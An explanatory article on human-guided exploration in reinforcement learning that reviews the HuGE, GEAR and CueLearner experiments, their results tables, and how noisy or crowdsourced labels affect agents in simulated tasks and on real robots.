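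The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. If ten people all label the step right from position 3 as bad, the agent that was 99% sure of that step takes it only 4% of the time. Policy shaping counts every repeated mistake as further evidence, so the agent recovers only if its own experience makes it even more certain of the step. A potential can't change the best policy, however many people make the same mistake.

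Counting labels for each state works in a small game but not for a robot arm, which almost never returns to exactly the same state. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the counts with a neural network that estimates from the labels whether an action is good, including in states that have no labels. In simulation, this method matched or beat the alternatives on average. The network can also spread a labelling mistake to similar states, as a learned reward does.

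## What the experiments on steering exploration showed

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE mainly on six simulated tasks. In Four Rooms and Maze, the agent navigates to a goal on a floor plan with walls. In Pusher, a robot arm pushes a puck around two walls. Kitchen is the task with the sliding cabinet, the microwave and the hinged cabinet. In Stacking, an arm with a suction gripper stacks three blocks in the right order, and in Bandu it builds a small castle from four pieces.

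A program labelled the states in these tests by calculating how far each one was from the goal and always picking the closer one, so no label was wrong. The table shows the distance to the goal at the end of training, averaged over four runs. The units differ between tasks, and in Kitchen, Stacking and Bandu the distance includes a fixed penalty for each unfinished stage.

| Task | HuGE | Reward fitted to comparisons | Hand-written reward | Reward only at the goal | Hindsight relabelling alone |
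|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 29.6 |
| Pusher | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 7.63 | 11.72 |
| Stacking | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Bandu | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.75 | 12.87 |

The three reward columns show agents trained with PPO to maximise a reward. The hand-written reward is the negative of the distance, which the program also used to answer the comparisons. HuGE got closest to the goal on every task except Maze, where PPO with the hand-written reward did slightly better.

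### Failure without a wrong label

In Stacking and Bandu, the agents trained on a reward fitted to comparisons learned almost nothing and ended about as far from the goal as agents whose reward was zero everywhere except at the goal. The labels were all correct, and PPO did no better when it received the hand-written reward directly, so label noise can't explain this result.

The cause could be poor exploration or badly chosen PPO settings. The hand-written reward, which the researchers hadn't tuned, could also have a false maximum of its own. The tasks themselves were within reach, since a policy that only imitated five demonstrations ended at 1.91 in Stacking and 4.21 in Bandu, much closer than any reward-maximising agent.

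HuGE solved Stacking with comparisons computed from the same distances. This supports the argument for separating the signal that guides exploration from the reward the agent maximises, because a function that ranks states well enough to guide exploration can still be a poor reward to maximise.

In Four Rooms and Maze, by contrast, PPO succeeded with the hand-written reward but not with a reward fitted to correct comparisons. Neighbouring rooms in Four Rooms are about 0.5 apart, so an average distance of 0.48 from the goal means the agent typically ended about one room short. Too few labels or a stale reward could explain these failures, but the policy networks also differed. The agent trained on comparisons had two layers of 256 and 64 units, while the other had four layers of 300 to 600 units.

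The Kitchen average of 3.43 has a standard deviation of 4.37, which is larger than the average. Three runs that ended at 0.9 and one that ended at 11 would give roughly these numbers, so the reward fitted to comparisons may have worked nearly as well as HuGE in most runs and failed completely in one.

The comparison between HuGE and PPO is also less direct than the table suggests, because they differ in more than how they use the labels. PPO learns from its latest attempts and then discards them, whereas HuGE keeps its recordings and turns each one into many examples. HuGE's goal selector also receives the goal as an input, while PPO's reward model does not. This could matter in Four Rooms, where the goal can be anywhere in the last room. HuGE as a whole beat PPO on a learned reward, but the results don't show how much of the advantage came from keeping the labels out of policy training.

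A more direct test would keep HuGE's data, network and breadcrumbs the same, and train one agent's policy on relabelled goals and another's on the scores.

### How much the labels contributed

The last column of the table shows the results without guided exploration. The policy still learned from relabelled recordings, as in HuGE, but it always headed for the final goal instead of a breadcrumb. It failed on all six tasks. Torne and colleagues explain that such a policy has to extrapolate how to reach places it has never been, and in a maze it tends to go straight towards the goal and run into a wall.

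HuGE adds breadcrumbs to this method and uses the labels to choose them. To separate the effect of the breadcrumbs from that of the labels, the researchers also tested an agent that returned to the least-visited states and used no labels. In Four Rooms, its average final distance from the goal was 0.13, compared with 1.15 for relabelling alone and 0.02 for HuGE. Returning and exploring without labels therefore achieved about 90% of HuGE's improvement over relabelling alone in that task.

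Labels should matter more in larger spaces. In a nine-room example, the agent without labels visited every room on its way to the goal, while the agent with labels took a much more direct route. In Stacking, most arrangements of the blocks are irrelevant, so a search without labels could waste far more time. This is only an expectation, because the researchers tested the least-visited method on just one of the six tasks, Four Rooms.

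The goal selector worked well with clean labels. When the researchers replaced its scores with exact distances, the agent ended 0.02 from the goal in Four Rooms, 0.4 in Maze, 0.06 in Pusher and 0.1 in Stacking, about as close as with HuGE. In Kitchen and Bandu it ended 1.06 and 1.00 from the goal, slightly further than with HuGE, though with four runs per task this difference may be chance.

Fitting a model to the comparisons also saved labels. In an alternative called dynamical distance learning, a person directly picks the state the agent should head for, and no model is trained on these choices. In Four Rooms, HuGE's goal selector needed 40% fewer labels than direct choices when the program gave labels every 15 or 100 attempts, and 59% fewer when it gave them every 500. Direct choices also became unreliable when labels were rare, as two of four runs failed with labels every 100 attempts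 and three of four failed with labels every 500. A fitted goal selector can score new states between labels, whereas a directly chosen state stays the same until someone picks another.

The agent needed about as many steps to succeed with five comparisons per session as with 20 or 100, but many more with only one. Collecting comparisons more often meant the agent needed fewer steps but more labels. How often to collect them depends on whether steps or labels are harder to get, and on a real robot it is usually steps.

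### The noise test

To imitate labellers who make mistakes, Torne and colleagues added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the distances the program compared. They did this only in Four Rooms, where the start is about 1.6 from the goal. More noise slowed learning, but the agent still reached the goal at every noise level they tried.

At a noise level of 1, the goal selector had three maxima, only one of them at the goal. If the three score about the same, the agent chooses breadcrumbs near each about a third of the time, so it wastes roughly two thirds of its attempts on the two false maxima. But the policy still learns to reach the goal, along with the other two places.

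This is the clearest demonstration that HuGE can tolerate false maxima. Torne and colleagues also argue that an agent that maximised these scores would get stuck at one of the wrong maxima, though they did not report running such an agent. They state this conditionally on their project page ("if we ran RL the policy would become biased and fail"), but in their paper's discussion they describe the failure as something they have shown.

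The argument is plausible, since an agent at one of three equally high maxima gains nothing by leaving. But an agent trained in the usual loop would keep sending clips from there to the labellers. If their mistakes were random, new answers could gradually lower the false maximum. Only by running the experiment could we find out whether this would happen before the agent settled.

Such a run would also need a clean-label run for comparison. Without one, a failure with noisy labels could not be attributed to the noise, because even the agent with a reward fitted to correct comparisons stopped about a room short on average in Four Rooms. Lee and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect agents that maximise a learned reward, but they chose tasks that need little exploration.

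The kind of noise matters too. Suppose the program adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to each of the two distances. The difference between them then has noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and if the true distances differ by $d$, the chance of a wrong label is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

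| Two states being compared | True difference | Wrong labels at a noise level of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Close together in one room | 0.1 | 47% |
| Centres of neighbouring rooms | 0.5 | 36% |
| The start and the goal | 1.6 | 13% |

These error rates are high, but the errors fall mostly on nearly equal states, as with the Stochastic teacher in B-Pref, so enough labels would still give the correct order. The test does not cover people who share a misunderstanding and prefer the wrong room every time. Such consistent errors could slow HuGE far more.

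Four Rooms is the easiest of the tasks to solve with noisy labels. If the labels were completely random, HuGE would choose its intermediate goals with almost no guidance, much like the least-visited method, which came close to solving this task. The same amount of noise could do far more harm in Stacking or Bandu, where an unguided search has many more useless arrangements to try.

Two further tests in Four Rooms have the same limitation. In the first, the program gave a label only if the two states differed by at least a set distance. Setting that distance to 0.5 is roughly like knowing which room each state is in but not where in the room. The agent still succeeded, but clearly more slowly. In the second, the researchers stopped updating the goal selector when the agent entered one of the earlier rooms. The agent still found the last room, but took longer the earlier the updates stopped.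 The researchers attribute its success to random exploration and the goal selector's ability to score places it has not seen.

### 109 volunteers and a simulated kitchen

The crowd experiment is useful because real people make errors that Gaussian noise doesn't imitate. The 109 volunteers gave 2,678 comparisons for the simulated kitchen, about 25 each. All were unpaid and knew someone involved in the project. About 41% lived in the United States and 30% in Spain, nearly half were aged 18 to 24, and 39% had a graduate or professional degree.

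The agent learned to open all three doors and did better than one trained on labels from the program. Torne and colleagues suggest that people may have given more useful information than the simple distance formula. For example, a volunteer can see that the gripper is well placed to pull a handle, while the formula uses only distances and finished stages.

The crowd's labels also gave better results than 1,670 labels from four annotators. The researchers conclude that having many different annotators did no harm. That is fair, but the crowd gave 60% more labels, so the comparison can't show that having many different annotators helped.

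The experiment shows that HuGE can learn a long task from untrained people's answers. It is weaker evidence about wrong labels, because the researchers did not report how many answers were wrong, although they could have checked each one against the program's distances. They compared the crowd with other sources of labels for HuGE, but not with an agent that maximised a reward fitted to the crowd's answers, so it is unknown whether these labels would have made such an agent stall. The volunteers had also watched a video of a successful attempt and seen worked examples, so they may have been more careful than strangers paid by the task.

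Smaller tests with human labels also covered Four Rooms, with 660 labels, and Pusher, with 2,780.

### Two tasks on a real robot

The researchers then trained a real robot, a LoCoBot with a small arm. In one task it moved socks to target places, and in the other it drew the letter U. The policy and the goal selector received camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. Both started from five imperfect demonstrations.

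One person labelled each task. The sock task took 130 labels during 20 hours of training according to the paper's main text, or about 30 hours according to its appendix, which is roughly one label every 9 to 14 minutes. The drawing task took 150 labels in six hours.

The crowd labelled only the simulated kitchen, so the robot results don't show whether HuGE can cope with a crowd's errors on real hardware. MIT News mistakenly reported that the researchers crowdsourced data from 109 people in 13 countries for the robot tests.

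The robot experiments show that HuGE can work with very few labels when people also provide demonstrations. Photos in MIT News show a finished U after 4,000 steps, or about 330 drawings at 12 steps each. Random drawing would need around 244 million drawings. The demonstrations must have helped a good deal, but the researchers did not report how far the robot would have got by imitating them without further training. They also did not report robot results for any competing method.

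To evaluate the drawings, two people scored them from 0 to 10. The robot did not learn from these scores.

### Breadcrumbs the robot can't reach

Without a reset after every attempt, HuGE can fail even when the labels are correct. For example, a robot may push a bowl into a corner and be unable to get it out. The goal selector may correctly score an earlier state, with the bowl near the target, as the best so far. The robot then tries to return to that state, but the policy has only learned to reach it from the usual starting position, so the bowl stays in the corner.

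*Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* introduced a successor to HuGE called GEAR (Guided Exploration for Autonomous Reinforcement learning), which checks whether a breadcrumb is within reach. GEAR fits a second model to the recordings to estimate how often the robot has gone from states like the current one to each candidate breadcrumb. GEAR drops candidates below a threshold and uses the human comparisons to choose among the rest. If none are left, the robot acts at random. The frequency is a reasonable guide to what the robot can reach because hindsight relabelling trains the policy on these same pairs of states, so the policy has practised the common pairs most.

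The researchers tested GEAR on four simulated tasks without resets, with four runs each. A program supplied the labels. GEAR learned all four tasks and did much better than HuGE, which often chose breadcrumbs that it couldn't reach and got trapped. In the pushing task, GEAR also reached a much larger share of its breadcrumbs, even though it picked a new one every five steps and HuGE had a whole attempt to reach one. The threshold needs tuning, however. Of the four values tried in a navigation task, 5 worked best.

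GEAR used crowds to train real robots. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room with 453 labels, given by 40 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl between two corners with 200 labels, given by 22 people in one hour. Both robots started from about ten demonstrations. Someone had to nudge the bowl out of a corner about once every half hour, so the robots were not completely autonomous.

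The researchers paid 50 cents for a set of 12 questions. In a simulated version of the study, four of the 12 had known answers, and the researchers accepted labels only from people who got at most one of these wrong and answered "I don't know" to at most one. They rejected 12 of 78 people. Someone who picks at random between the two states has a 31% chance of getting at most one of four wrong. If all 12 rejected people were guessing, about five other guessers would have passed, so the check probably removed most, but not all, of the careless answers.

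The remaining 66 people provided 445 labels for Four Rooms. The agent learned about as well from these as from labels by 29 volunteers with mostly technical backgrounds, by one expert or by one non-expert. This again shows that the method can use ordinary people's answers. However, the screening had already removed some of the worst answers, and Four Rooms is the task where an agent needs labels least.

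All six researchers behind GEAR had also worked on HuGE, so its results are not an independent replication.

### Asking which way to turn

In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich tested a different way to steer exploration. They asked the labeller how the agent should change its last action, instead of which of two states was better. When a robot chooses a direction to walk in, the labeller can answer that it should turn further clockwise or anticlockwise, or keep the same direction.

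CueLearner fits a model to these answers. For a state $s$ and a proposed action $a_k$, the model predicts a small correction $\varphi(s, a_k)$, and the system applies it repeatedly:

$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \varphi(s, a_k)$$

If the agent proposes a heading of 90° and the model twice predicts a 20° turn to the right, the heading becomes 110° and then 130°. The system repeats the correction until it is close to zero or until it reaches a fixed number of repetitions. It corrects headings in every second training attempt, and stops correcting them altogether after a set number of attempts.

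CueLearner's agent learns from a separate reward for completing the task, so the corrections affect only what it experiences. A wrong correction can waste an attempt, but the agent earns no reward for following it. Like HuGE, CueLearner separates exploration from the definition of success, but instead of a goal state, it needs a way to detect success.

Schiavi and colleagues tested this on simulated billiards, where the agent earned 1 point for each ball it pocketed, and on a four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal 5 to 15 metres away without colliding. They used a program to supply the labels and averaged the results over five runs.

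In billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections reduced the number of training steps by about a third. Getting the same improvement from good-or-bad labels on single actions took five times as many labels. In the walking task, ordinary reinforcement learning was ineffective, but the agent learned the task with 350 to 500 corrections. Reaching the same performance with good-or-bad labels took almost ten times as many labels.

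This is probably because a "bad" label gives so little information about what to do instead. The researchers counted a billiards shot as good if its direction was within 5° of the right one, so only one random shot in 36 would be good, and the labeller would mostly answer "bad". Each "bad" label rules out only 10 of 360 degrees, while "further clockwise" rules out about half of them.

With demonstrations, the walking task needed even fewer labels, only 50 to 100. Simply heading towards the goal worked about as well as the demonstrations, so the task may not have needed much guidance. In billiards, corrections worked as well as the same number of demonstrations, or slightly better.

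The researchers also gave 500 labels themselves in under 40 minutes, trained a walking policy in simulation and used it on a real four-legged robot. The robot got through several obstacle courses with few collisions, but they did not measure a success rate or compare the result with another method. They also did not compare CueLearner with HuGE, or test what happens when many of the corrections are wrong.

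Another experiment by Schiavi and colleagues did show that wrong corrections can do harm when they control the robot directly. They took a finished walking policy, moved it to a building with doorways and narrow corridors, and applied learned corrections to its actions without further training. Corrections of up to 180° lowered its success rate from 68% to 61% and raised its collision rate from 4% to 21%. Corrections from a path-planning program with the same limit raised success to 93%, so large corrections could have helped if the model had predicted them correctly. Limiting the learned corrections to 60° reduced the harm but didn't improve on the original policy.
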